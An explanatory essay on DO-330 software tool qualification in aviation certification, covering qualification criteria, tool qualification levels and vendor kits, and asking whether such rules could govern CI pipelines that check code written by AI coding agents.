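# Tool Qualification Under DO-330 and Whether It Could Govern Automated Tests of AI-Written Code

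## When aviation rules require a tool to be qualified

Tool qualification is how a maker of aircraft or aircraft equipment gets an aviation authority's permission to rely on a software tool's output without checking it again. Companies that build flight controls, engine controllers or cockpit displays use many programs to write and test the software inside them. Some of these programs do work that certification standards require, such as checking source code against a coding standard. To accept such a program's output as it stands, a company must first show that the program is dependable for that use. DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), explains how. RTCA, a US standards body whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and regulators, wrote it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which publishes the equivalent text as ED-215.

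Ordinary software development now has a similar trust problem. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little human direction. Its changes commonly go through a continuous integration (CI) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that build and test each proposed change and report pass or fail. A test runner in the pipeline executes the tests, compares actual with expected results and records whether each test passed. Where a team accepts whatever passes, these results replace a human check. Could rules like aviation's govern the pipelines used to decide whether AI-written code is accepted? RTCA and EUROCAE wrote DO-330 years before coding agents existed, so an answer has to start with what the rules require of tools in general.

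### How authorities approve aircraft software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in the EU. Both approve software as part of the product that carries it. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its certification staff, covers software in two main settings: type certificates, which approve the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and technical standard order authorisations, which approve single items of equipment.

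Both agencies accept DO-178C, whose European equivalent is ED-12C, as the standard for this software. A safety assessment of the whole system classes each function's possible failures by severity, and the result gives the software a level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). The level determines which objectives the project must meet, and only level A requires the full set. An objective is one thing the project has to show, for example that the source code follows the coding standard. DO-178C also describes activities that can satisfy each objective and the evidence that would show it has been met.

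A large share of the objectives concern verification, which consists of reviews, analyses and tests. In a review, an engineer reads a document or a piece of code against a checklist. An analysis determines a property of the software, such as the longest time a routine could take to run. A test executes the code and compares its behavior with the requirements. These checks overlap on purpose. Frédéric Pothon of the firm ACG Solutions describes "multiple verification filters" as one of the main principles of DO-178C in an early guide to DO-330, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013). A tool that takes over one of these checks therefore serves as one of the filters.

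Under the FAA order, the authority's staff check this work primarily by sampling rather than repeating all of it. They might trace one system requirement through the design, source code and object code to its test cases and results. Before a formal certification test, they also confirm that any tool that needs qualification has it or, if the qualification work is unfinished, that the project has documented the tool's exact configuration. Certification credit is the authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. Qualification earns a tool this credit only within one specific airborne system, so a vendor can sell a package of data that reduces the qualification work, but not a tool that is already qualified for every customer.

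### What triggers qualification

RTCA and EUROCAE sell their standards, so the most useful free account of when a tool must be qualified is a five-page paper, *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software. The Forum, which was a joint user group of the two bodies, wrote it in response to complaints from developers of unmanned aircraft that qualification limited their choice of tools and held back innovation. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) traces the matter to a March 2019 request to examine whether the software standards were fit for unmanned aircraft. The Forum's paper is labeled as educational material, not official guidance, but it follows the wording of the standards closely.

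According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool needs qualification only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and the project does not verify its output. This applies whether a vendor or the project's own engineers wrote the tool. DO-330's definition of a tool also includes "a functional part thereof", which would let a project treat one function of a larger system as the tool.

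The Forum breaks the decision into four steps:

1. If the project does not use the tool to show that it has met an objective, the tool needs no qualification.
2. If the tool could put an error into the software, it still needs no qualification provided that the project verifies its outputs independently of the tool. Those outputs may be requirements, architecture, source code, executable code or configuration data.
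3. If the tool cannot put an error into the software but could fail to detect one, it needs no qualification provided that the project independently verifies its output. That check must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminated, reduced or automated.
4. In every other case the tool needs qualification.

A compiler translates source code into the executable code that the aircraft's computer runs. The Forum names it as a typical example of a tool that needs no qualification, because the project's software and system tests exercise that executable code. The exemption applies even though a faulty compiler could introduce an error that no one reading the source code would see.

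The Forum's paper does not discuss test runners, so applying its steps to one requires inference. Suppose a project uses a runner to execute its tests and offers the recorded passes as evidence that the executable code meets its requirements. Meeting those requirements is an objective, so the project is using the runner to show compliance. The runner writes no part of the flight software, so it cannot insert an error into it, but it can miss one. For example, a bug in the comparison could turn a failure into a pass, as could a skipped test that the runner counts as successful or a results file left over from the previous day. The runner therefore needs qualification unless an engineer rechecks the actual results against the expected ones.

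The recheck must confirm the activity that the tool took over, so checking that the summary page is all green would not be enough. By the same reasoning, neither would the common habit of investigating each failed test and accepting each pass. That habit exposes false failures, which waste time, but misses false passes, which are the errors that matter for safety.

The compiler can go unqualified because tests check its output. That reason no longer holds if the test runner is of unknown quality and nobody checks the results it reports. The same would be true of any other tool whose errors the tests are supposed to catch, including a coding agent.

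The amount of work qualification takes depends on the software level and on which of DO-178C's three criteria describes the tool's use. Criterion 1 covers tools that could put an error into the software, while Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could only miss one. Criterion 2 applies if the project also uses the tool's results to justify dropping or reducing some other activity, and Criterion 3 applies if it does not. The software level and the criterion together determine which of five levels of rigour the tool needs.

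### From DO-178B to DO-330

The requirement to qualify tools predates DO-330. DO-178 first appeared in 1982, and its second revision, DO-178B of December 1992, had a section on qualifying tools that divided them into two kinds. Development tools could introduce an error into the airborne software, and the project had to qualify them to much the same standard as the software itself. Verification tools could only fail to detect an error, and their qualification was much less demanding. The project had to show that the tool did what its user needed under normal operating conditions.

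Engineers struggled to apply DO-178B's criteria for tool qualification. In April 1999 the FAA issued an eleven-page notice, *Guidelines for the Qualification of Software Tools Using RTCA/DO-178B*, to clarify criteria that were "often misinterpreted" and that led to "inconsistent application in the field". The notice did not change the intent of DO-178B. The trouble apparently persisted, because the FAA issued a second notice with the same title in January 2001, for the same stated reason.

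Pothon points to two places where DO-178B was hard to follow. First, it treated the document that states what the user needs the tool to do as equivalent to software requirements in one paragraph, and as a substitute for the higher-level system requirements in another. Second, its rules for development tools were circular. These tools had to meet the objectives for airborne software, which included the section on qualifying tools, so a project that qualified one tool could also have to qualify the tools it had used to do so. DO-330 kept this second layer of qualification but gave it separate rules.

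In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee to revise DO-178B (*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, 2012). RTCA published DO-178C and DO-330 on 13 December 2011, together with three supplements on particular programming techniques. The three criteria replaced the terms "development tool" and "verification tool", and the old verification tools were split between two of the criteria according to how much credit the project claims.

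The supplements add to DO-178C and cannot be used without it. The committee could have handled tools the same way, but it made DO-330 independent of any industry, for reasons that Pothon sets out. The members thought automated tools were potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis, and they wanted to encourage their use, provided there was assurance that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual process it replaced. They also saw no reason to limit this assurance to aircraft. A vendor would have more reason to qualify a tool if one process covered several industries, and buyers in those industries would have more and better tools to choose from.

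Because of this independence, DO-330 specifies what to do at each level of rigour but leaves open which tools need qualifying. An industry's own standard has to declare that DO-330 applies, define the criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and set out how those criteria determine the level of rigour. DO-178C does this for airborne software and DO-278A for air traffic management ground systems. DO-330 reprints the DO-278A section in an appendix as a model for other fields. Anyone who wanted to apply DO-330 to CI pipelines for AI-written code would therefore have to write those provisions first.

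### Guidance that is not law

In the United States, the binding rules are the airworthiness regulations in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, not DO-178C or DO-330. An FAA advisory circular, AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), links the standards to those regulations. It describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software complies, and it states that it is not mandatory. However, a company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects, which includes satisfying every objective for its software level and providing the supporting data on request. For tool qualification, the circular accepts the relevant section of DO-178C together with DO-330 as a suitable method.

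Europe's equivalent is EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), where AMC stands for acceptable means of compliance. The two agencies aligned the texts as far as they could, but EASA is more explicit about alternative methods. An alternative must meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product or article.

In practice, applicants have less freedom than "not mandatory" suggests. The FAA order assumes that they will propose DO-178B or DO-178C, and it warns that any other means may require additional policy for each project. A company that proposes another method must persuade the authority that it is good enough, with no published list of objectives to cite, so most would probably rather follow one of the two standards.

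The circular still lets a company with established processes under the older DO-178B, including its processes for qualifying tools, keep using them for new software if it meets the FAA's conditions. For example, the processes must have no known deficiencies, the company must not claim that the software satisfies DO-178C, and neither the software processes nor the development environment may change significantly. The circular does not mention AI, but a company that brought coding agents into such an environment would have a hard time arguing that the change was not significant.

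The FAA website lists AC 20-115D as active, and EASA still carries AMC 20-115D in its online rules. In its June status report to RTCA, the FAA (2026) lists a successor to the US circular, AC 20-115E, tied to DO-395, a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software that RTCA is still working on. A year earlier, the FAA (2025) had described AC 20-115E only as a potential revision.

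DO-330 is also due for revision. In December 2025, RTCA accepted a report listing requested changes to DO-330 and two related documents, and approved new terms of reference for the committee that will make them, according to its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). EUROCAE is working jointly with RTCA on the revision, and its *Aviation Software Standards* page lists June 2029 as the target for ED-215A, the revised European equivalent of DO-330. The 2011 text is therefore likely to remain the working standard for some years.

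## What evidence a qualified test tool needs

Most tools that need qualification fall under TQL-5, the lowest of DO-330's five tool qualification levels (TQLs). At every software level, TQL-5 covers a tool that can miss an error in the flight software but cannot insert one, provided the project claims credit only for the check the tool itself performs. A test runner would normally be TQL-5. *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330* (Ibrahim and Durak, 2021), a survey, includes programs that determine pass or fail status among the verification tools that may need qualification.

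The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 14 objectives for a tool at TQL-5, against 76 at TQL-1. The Forum's example of a TQL-1 tool is a generator that turns diagrams into source code for level A software, where nobody reviews that code against the diagrams. The Forum describes TQL-5 as a "full black box approach" because the project needs no record of how the tool was built. The evidence concerns what the tool does once the project has installed it. By that logic, it would not matter at TQL-5 whether a person or a coding agent had written the test runner, although the Forum does not discuss that case.

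*Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* (2023), by Zhou, Chen and Zhang, three engineers in the Chinese avionics industry, breaks down the objective totals. Of the 14 objectives at TQL-5, six concern the tool's operation, two configuration management, two quality assurance and four liaison with the certification authority. The total rises to 38 at TQL-4, where the project also needs tool requirements that describe every function of the tool and must show that the tool complies with them. TQL-1 to TQL-3 each have 70 or more objectives.

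### The seven operational objectives

DO-330 groups its objectives into eleven tables, T-0 to T-10, one more than DO-178C has. Pothon explains that the committee added Table T-0 to collect everything about using the tool in a project, as opposed to developing it. Two terms recur in that table. The Tool Operational Requirements (TOR) state what the user needs the tool to do and the conditions of its use. The tool operational environment consists of the computers, operating system and settings the project uses to run the tool.

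| No. | What the project must show | At TQL-5? | Who does it for a bought tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the tool needs qualification, and at which level | Yes | User |
| 2 | The TOR exist | Yes | Vendor drafts, user completes |
| 3 | The tool is installed in its operational environment | Yes | User |
| 4 | The TOR are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent | No | Vendor |
| 5 | The installed tool complies with the TOR | Yes | Vendor |
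| 6 | The TOR are sufficient and correct for the credit claimed | Yes | User |
| 7 | The tool meets the needs of the project's software process | Yes | User |

The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues gives six operational objectives at TQL-5 without naming the one that is omitted. By elimination, it is probably objective 4, the review of whether the TOR are well written. The need for qualification has to be settled at every level. DO-178B already qualified verification tools by their compliance with the TOR, which presupposes that the TOR exist and that someone has installed the tool. Pothon discusses validation, which objectives 6 and 7 cover, as part of TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4* (2020) quotes the four criteria for the remaining objective, the TOR review. A TQL-5 project can skip this review as a separate exercise, but a vague requirement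 will still cause trouble when an engineer tries to write a test for it.

### From the plan to the requirements

An applicant begins a certification project with a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), which describes to the authority how the project will meet the objectives of DO-178C. The PSAC lists each tool that needs qualification, its qualification level, and the reasons for the credit claimed.

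Tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need a separate tool qualification plan. DO-330 is inconsistent about TQL-5. Its text asks for the plan only at the four higher levels, while Table T-10 lists it for all five. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a TQL-5 tool does not need a separate plan, provided that the PSAC contains at least:

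- a functional overview of the tool and its interfaces;
- the qualification data that the project will produce;
- any further considerations that could affect the qualification, such as a bought tool, reuse of earlier data, reliance on service history, or the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic;
- the division of responsibilities between organisations.

The PSAC must also describe, or refer to, how the project will write the TOR, install the tool, and verify and validate it (Forum for Aeronautical Software, *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives*, 2018).

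The project then writes the TOR. Zhou and colleagues' TOR cover the tool's functions and technical features, operating environment, installation, operating modes (including failure modes) and abnormal inputs. Pothon points out that the TOR can leave out functions the user does not rely on. The developer's tool requirements, which are necessary from TQL-4 upwards, must be complete.

None of these sources gives sample requirements for a test runner, but the same headings suggest what they might look like. The runner would have to execute every test on the approved list. It would record a pass only where the actual result matches the expected one within a stated tolerance, and a failure where a test crashes, times out or returns nothing. It would report skipped tests as skipped and record which build of the software it tested. The TOR would also specify the operating system version and the settings.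 The runner's charts and email notifications could be left out of the TOR, since no credit depends on them.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks the installed tool against the TOR. Validation checks whether the TOR, and the tool itself, are adequate for the credit the project claims. DO-178C leaves validation of software requirements to the systems engineers, who decide what the software is for. DO-330 includes validation because, as Pothon explains, a tool has to meet its user's needs whether or not the TOR mention them.

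Validation has two parts. The first is a review on paper, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) describes as checking that the TOR are sufficient and correct to cover the process, as described in the PSAC, that the tool will eliminate, reduce or automate. The second is running the tool in its operational environment to confirm that it meets all the needs of the project's software process.

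A tool can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose engineers used to compare each test's output values and response times with the expected ones, and the applicant claims credit in the PSAC for a runner that replaces this comparison. The TOR cover output values but not response times. The runner satisfies every requirement in the TOR, so it passes verification. The TOR should still fail the paper review, because nothing now checks response times.

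Pothon describes a concrete way to qualify another piece of test equipment, the emulator, which imitates the aircraft's computer so that tests can run on ordinary machines. A project must qualify the emulator at TQL-5 if it uses the emulated tests to show that the code is compatible with the real computer. Engineers can run a representative set of tests in both environments and compare the results. The project may then run tests on the emulator alone, but only those for which it has shown the two environments to be equivalent. For a test runner, the closest counterpart would be a set of tests whose correct verdicts the engineers already know, including some that should fail.

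TQL-5 requires little evidence about how a tool behaves in abnormal conditions. The committee meant it to match DO-178B's standard for verification tools, which covered only normal operating conditions. The objectives that require developers to test a tool's robustness apply only at higher levels. This could be a weakness for a CI pipeline, where false passes seem most likely when something has gone wrong, such as when a disk fills up halfway through a run or the operating system kills a test process. A project that wants assurance about such events should write them into the TOR, which would bring them under the TQL-5 checks.

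### Configuration, quality assurance and known problems

The two configuration management objectives at TQL-5 are modest. The project has to identify the items under configuration control, such as the exact versions of the tool and its test cases, and archive them.

Quality assurance also accounts for two of the 14 objectives, the only ones that require independence. Quality staff must obtain assurance that the work followed the approved plans and carry out a conformity review of the tool. Since a TQL-5 tool has no plans of its own, the Forum reads "plans" as including the passages about the tool in the PSAC.

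The evidence for three of the four objectives on dealings with the authority is the plan and a closing summary of what the project did. The other objective, new in DO-330, requires the project to analyse the tool's known problems for any effect on the TOR. Pothon concedes that this can be difficult without data from the vendor, but the committee wanted the analysis because a known limitation might reduce the credit a project can claim.

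Suppose a test runner's public bug list includes a fault that drops the last result when tests run in parallel. A project that runs its tests one at a time can record that the fault does not affect its TOR. Any other project has to change the version, prohibit the parallel setting or claim less credit. Widely used open-source runners may be easier to analyse than commercial products, because their bug lists are usually public.

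### What the authority sees

Under the FAA's advisory circular, the applicant submits the data that DO-178C and DO-330 list for submission and makes any other data available on request. For a TQL-5 tool, the submission can be very short. The Forum's FTP1015 allows the project to describe the tool in the PSAC at the start and in the Software Accomplishment Summary at the end. The tool's configuration details can go into the project's index of its whole development environment. The TOR, the test cases and results, and the quality records can stay with the company unless the authority asks for them.

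The circular makes the applicant responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing the data. It also allows the FAA to stay out of the liaison process, and the applicant can then treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the required data. It is therefore possible that no official will ever read the TOR of a particular TQL-5 tool. The assurance then depends on the company's own engineers and quality staff, and on their knowing that the FAA could ask to see it.

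### Why a vendor's kit is not enough

A vendor designs a commercial tool before it knows who will buy it, so it cannot work from a buyer's TOR. DO-330 therefore splits the TOR, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) explains. The vendor writes a "developer-TOR" based on assumptions about what its customers will need, then builds and verifies the tool against it. The Forum calls this pre-qualification. Each buyer assesses the developer-TOR, adds any further requirements and a description of how it will use the tool, and carries out the validation. A buyer may write these additions long after the vendor finished the tool.

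Vendors sell their share of the work as a qualification kit. The kits that Ibrahim and Durak examined commonly included a user manual, a default TOR, template plans, test cases and a means of running them automatically. The kit for BTC's testing tools covers 600 software units but supports qualification only to TQL-5. Customers of VectorCAST, an automated software testing platform, send the vendor a description of the intended use and a configuration file for their operational environment, and the vendor returns a package made for that environment.

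Even a customised package leaves work for the buyer. The vendor cannot decide what credit the buyer will claim, so it cannot confirm that the TOR cover that credit. It may also have tested the tool on computers that differ from the buyer's. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1016 DO-330/ED-215 Developer* (2018) says the vendor's plan should give users the information they need to find such gaps. That information could include unsatisfied objectives and tests the vendor left out because its own environment was not representative. The Forum's *FTP1007* (2020) clarifies that the applicant or user is also responsible for the conformity review. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a design paper for a qualifiable modelling tool, likewise assigns "full responsibility" for qualification to the tool user.

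Pothon stresses that a project can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from the vendor, since the objectives concern the tool's use. A company could in principle qualify an open-source test runner without help from its maintainers by writing the whole TOR itself and testing the runner against it. At TQL-4 the company would also need tool requirements and architectural detail. DO-330 lets an applicant supply such data when a bought tool lacks it, but this would take much more work.

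### Tools that test the tool, and people who test it

A program used to check a test runner may also need qualification, depending on the test runner's level, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017). If the test runner is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the program needs qualification on the same grounds as a tool used for airborne software. It needs the same level as the test runner if it could insert an error into the test runner, and TQL-5 if it could only miss one.

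If the developers of a TQL-1 code generator rely on a coverage analyser to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the generator, the analyser needs TQL-5. Any program they use to test the analyser needs no qualification, because the requirement to qualify supporting tools stops at TQL-5. The Forum derives this from the standard's planning table, which contains the objective to assess supporting tools. None of that table's objectives apply at TQL-5.

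This fits the black-box approach well for development tools, because an authority that does not need to know how engineers built the tool has little reason to ask which compiler they used. It fits less well for programs that test the tool. A faulty test script could report that a test runner handles timeouts correctly when it does not, and no objective requires the project to qualify the script. The obvious safeguard is for an engineer to read the results, at least for the tests on which most of the credit depends.

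At TQL-5, DO-330 also allows a tool's developers to write its tests. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the developers should not create the test cases for the tool's operational verification and validation, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning* (2024). The lower three levels have no such requirement, so one engineer could write an in-house test runner and all of its tests. An engineer who misunderstood how the runner should treat a skipped test would probably make the same mistake in both. This is a common-cause error, a single mistake that affects both a product and the check on it. The same risk would arise if one coding agent wrote the runner and its tests, which TQL-5 would not forbid.

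### Moving up a level on service history

Project teams sometimes want more credit from a tool than TQL-5 supports. DO-178C separates two kinds of claim for tools that can miss errors but not introduce them. Under Criterion 3, the team claims credit only for the check the tool performs. Under Criterion 2, it also uses the tool's results to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a team that claims its source code checker finds a certain type of error, and so reduces testing for that type. At software levels A and B, Criterion 2 requires TQL-4.

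Pothon describes a way to get there in stages:

1. The project qualifies the tool at TQL-5 under Criterion 3 and continues the other activity.
2. While it uses the tool, it records the tool's service history.
3. If the records show that the other activity never detected an error, the project proposes to drop that activity.
4. It then claims TQL-4 on the basis of the original qualification and the service history.

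The strength of this evidence depends on whether the other activity could have caught an error that the tool missed, since a reviewer who approves everything also produces a clean record. DO-330's guidance on service history is equivalent to DO-178C's guidance for airborne software. Pothon thinks it may still be very difficult to claim credit for service history with airborne software, but that the situation "could be different" for tools.

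Ibrahim and Durak list confidence from past use among the qualification methods that DO-330 does not accept, yet they also present service history as a way to go from TQL-5 to TQL-4. Both statements can be right if history can supplement a qualification but not replace one. Neither they nor Pothon gives an example of a project that used service history to go from TQL-5 to TQL-4.

### Test tools that companies have put through the process

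Few accounts of real qualifications have been published, and they tend to report few results. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) presents a case study of automated test equipment that was developed in-house and whose qualification followed DO-178B. It compares that process with what DO-330 would require, and explores how a project could reuse a previously qualified tool by analysing the impact of changes.

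Pothon's guide indicates that DO-330 still requires no data about the development of such tools, but is more specific about the content of the Tool Operational Requirements (TOR) and adds validation objectives and an analysis of known problems. The FAA's circular allows a verification tool qualified under DO-178B to stay under the old process if a project is updating software approved under DO-178B, the software is to be declared equivalent to DO-178C, and the tool needs only TQL-5. If the new criteria require TQL-4, the project should requalify the tool.

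For test tools with complicated algorithms, some developers have qualified only part of the tool. Ibrahim and Durak describe a method by Brauer, Peleska and Schulze for model-based testing, in which a program derives tests from a formal model of the required behaviour. After the tests have run, a separate mechanism replays each execution against the model and identifies those that went wrong. The developers qualify only the replay mechanism and its interface with the software under test. A related paper, *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013), reports that one such tool, RT-Tester, has been qualified. It justifies the effort by arguing that undetected failures in a test tool could mask errors in the system under test.

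Zhou and colleagues give a fuller account of a tool under DO-330. Their project was developing software for the transceiver of a weather radar on a large aircraft, and no commercial tool met its needs. The engineers built FPT Tool to send data to the software under test and capture its replies. The tool replaced manual testing and nobody directly verified its output, so it needed qualification.

The flight software was level C, and the paper assigns the tool to Criterion 2 and therefore to TQL-5. The paper's reason is that the tool might fail to detect an error within its intended use, but that is its own definition of Criterion 3. The mix-up has no effect at level C, where both criteria lead to TQL-5. At level A or B, it would have raised the requirement from TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, to TQL-4, which has 38.

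The team did more than TQL-5 requires. It wrote a separate tool qualification plan, with sections on configuration management and quality assurance, and documented the tool's architecture. It derived the TOR from the radar's system requirements, software requirements and interface documents. Most of the verification used automated test scripts, but people reviewed the results, as is necessary when the scripts are unqualified.

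The tool runs on Windows, whose standard libraries contain many functions that the tool never calls. The engineers also planned an analysis to show that these functions could not introduce incorrect information into the files the tool generates, either directly or through what the tool displays to its user. A test runner in a CI pipeline typically depends on far more outside code, so a comparable analysis would be much more work.

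When Zhou and colleagues wrote their paper, the plan had gone to the customer and the authority for the first of four reviews, and the closing summary was due at the last. They conclude that the approach is feasible and has made "substantial progress", but they do not report how many faults the tool's tests found, how many hours the work took or whether the authority accepted the result. The case is good evidence that an ordinary engineering team can prepare a TQL-5 qualification for its own test tool, but weaker evidence about how reliable a tool is at the end of the process.

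NASA has published much more complete files, though for tools that analyse software mathematically rather than by running tests. Between 2014 and 2016 it paid for two studies that simulated DO-330 qualifications. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the work of a team led by Rockwell Collins on the model checker Kind 2. A parallel NASA page covers the work of a team led by Kestrel Technology on Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. NASA released the documents to help applicants and authorities. Because the qualifications were simulated, the files show what a package can contain but not what an authority would accept for a particular aircraft.

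## The case for qualifying the checker and leaving the AI agent unqualified

A coding agent that writes flight software can insert errors into it, so the agent falls under Criterion 1, the most demanding class of tool use in DO-178C. If nobody verified the code it wrote, the agent would need TQL-1 for level A software, and its developers would have to document its requirements, design and testing. It is hard to see how they could do this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training and has no detailed specification to test against.

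However, DO-178C requires no qualification for a tool whose output the project verifies, and another tool can do some of the verifying. A company could therefore leave the agent unqualified and qualify the pipeline that checks the agent's code. The pipeline is much easier to qualify because it does a narrow job that engineers can specify, and it changes only when they change it. The company could also switch to a newer agent without requalifying the pipeline, since it never claimed certification credit for the old agent.

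DO-330 supports this approach in FAQ D.7, an appendix entry about using a qualified tool to check an unqualified tool's output. Pothon notes in his 2013 guide that the FAQs explain the standard and are not new guidance. An applicant can cite D.7 as the committee's reading of its own rules, but still has to meet those rules.

### Two code generators and a comparison

*Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) gives an example of this kind using autocode generators, which translate a design model, such as a control diagram, into source code. Two separately developed generators translate the same model. The production generator writes the code that will run on the aircraft, and the reference generator writes a version used only as the expected answer. A comparison program then reports any differences.

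A single generator whose code nobody verified would need TQL-1 at software level A, TQL-2 at level B, TQL-3 at level C and TQL-4 at level D. In the paired arrangement, the production generator needs no qualification at any level. The reference generator and the comparison program need only TQL-5, because nothing they produce enters the aircraft. This classification holds as long as the project claims credit only for verifying the source code.

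Pothon treats the reference generator and the comparison program as one tool because neither performs a complete check alone. The generator doesn't verify anything, and the comparison program can show that two versions of the code are equivalent but not that they meet the requirements.

Companies already sell checkers based on this principle. MathWorks' *What can Simulink Code Inspector do for you?* (2014) describes a product that compares C code generated by Embedded Coder, another MathWorks product, with the model it was generated from. A later MathWorks poster cites FAQ D.7 for a workflow in which a qualified verification tool checks the files from an unqualified generation tool. *ASTERIOS Checker* describes a qualified checker that lets developers use a relatively complex code generation engine for software at the highest certification level.

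By analogy, the coding agent corresponds to the production generator and the CI pipeline to the checker. Some research tools already work this way. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) presents a toolchain that applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the code. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had language models write versions of two modules and classified the generated versions of one module as not verified, although the human reference version had passed functional verification. The checks needed no information about the models to reject their code, and the reported reasons for rejection include violations of required rules in MISRA-C, a coding standard for C.

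### Four ways to use a pipeline

No published source classifies CI pipelines under DO-178C's criteria, so the table below is an inference from the definitions. It assumes that an unqualified agent writes the flight software.

| How the project uses the pipeline | Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers review the agent's code and recheck the test results | None | No qualification | No qualification | No qualification | No qualification |
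| Automatic verdicts replace the recheck of test results, but engineers still review the code | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| A pass also justifies dropping the code review | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Nothing verifies the agent's code | 1 (for the agent) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |

Teams that want agents to work at full speed will most want to drop the code review, since reading every change takes far longer than running the tests. The TQL-4 requirement at levels A and B reflects the loss of that review. Pothon explains that a Criterion 2 claim removes one of DO-178C's verification filters on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough to make that filter useless. Qualification can show that the tool works as specified, but the project would still have to show that the tests find everything a reviewer would have found. Tests miss some kinds of error, since code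 can pass every test and still break the coding standard.

A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, can also reduce manual review. If it checks the coding rules and the project claims credit only for those rules, the use falls under Criterion 3, even though a reviewer used to do the same check. A project could therefore replace its code review piece by piece with tools that each do one of the reviewer's checks. This would require more tools, but each would need only TQL-5.

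A project could also end up in the last row of the table unintentionally. The Forum for Aeronautical Software exempts a Criterion 1 tool from qualification only if the project verifies its output "independently of the tool". If the agent writes both the code and the tests and nobody reviews either, the pipeline would still report a result, but the agent would have decided what counts as a pass. An authority could reasonably conclude that nothing independent had verified the code and that the agent needed qualification.

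### What the pipeline can check

FAQ D.7 covers four considerations. The qualified tool should cover the verification objectives that apply to the unqualified tool's output, and it should run under the right operating conditions. The two tools should not share an error, and the unqualified tool should not be able to interfere with the qualified one. According to Pothon, covering the verification objectives was the main concern.

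DO-178C sets six objectives for source code. They refer to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. The middle column below follows Pothon's analysis of what a qualified checker would have to do, and the last column applies it to a CI pipeline.

| Source code objective | What a qualified checker would have to do | What a CI pipeline could do |
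|---|---|---|
| Complies with low-level requirements | Establish that the code is correct and find undocumented functions | Partly: tests sample the required behaviour, and coverage analysis finds code that no test reached |
| Complies with the software architecture | Find every departure, including in data flow and control flow | Partly, if the architecture is in a form that a program can read |
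| Is verifiable | Check clearly defined rules | Yes, for rules such as a limit on complexity |
| Conforms to standards | Check the rules of the coding standard | Yes, for the rules that an analyser covers |
| Is traceable to low-level requirements | Find every requirement that the code does not implement | Partly: a script can find missing links, but not judge whether a link is right |
| Is accurate and consistent | Check what it can, leaving the rest to other methods | Partly: execution time, stack usage and arithmetic need separate analysis or tests |

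A pipeline that only runs tests would leave people to check most of the objectives in this table. It would earn credit mainly toward a separate set of objectives, on whether the executable code meets its requirements. To cover more of the source code objectives, a project has to add other tools. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project that used a commercial suite, LDRA, to measure code quality and structural coverage for level B software. The project also used formal verification, or mathematical proof about the code, to support the objectives on verifiability and accuracy.

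*DO-178C Traceability*, by a developer who publishes as leocamello, describes a project in which AI output is only a draft. Ordinary scripts calculate the coverage percentages and build the matrices that link requirements to code and tests. The developer has written more than 700 tests for these scripts and argues that they are "qualifiable" because anyone can read them and they always give the same output for the same input. A person still has to review the draft, because the scripts can check that a function is labeled with a requirement but not that it meets the requirement.

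The harder problem is specifying what the checker should detect. For a code generator, Pothon suggests requiring the checker to report a given error if the code for a given model element is not exactly a given sequence. He thinks such requirements may still be more complex to develop than the generator's own. The engineers would also need enough tests to show that the checker finds errors in every permitted combination of model elements. Projects have used this approach successfully for generators of configuration files and databases, whose correct content they can define in advance. For source code generated from design models, they generally need several tools plus manual review.

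Commercial checkers keep the problem manageable by limiting the input. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* explains that Simulink Code Inspector supports only a subset of modelling features, and that a compatibility checker confirms a model stays within that subset before inspection begins. A coding agent, by contrast, may receive a requirement in ordinary English that thousands of different programs could satisfy, so nobody could write a requirement for the checker that names the exact code to expect.

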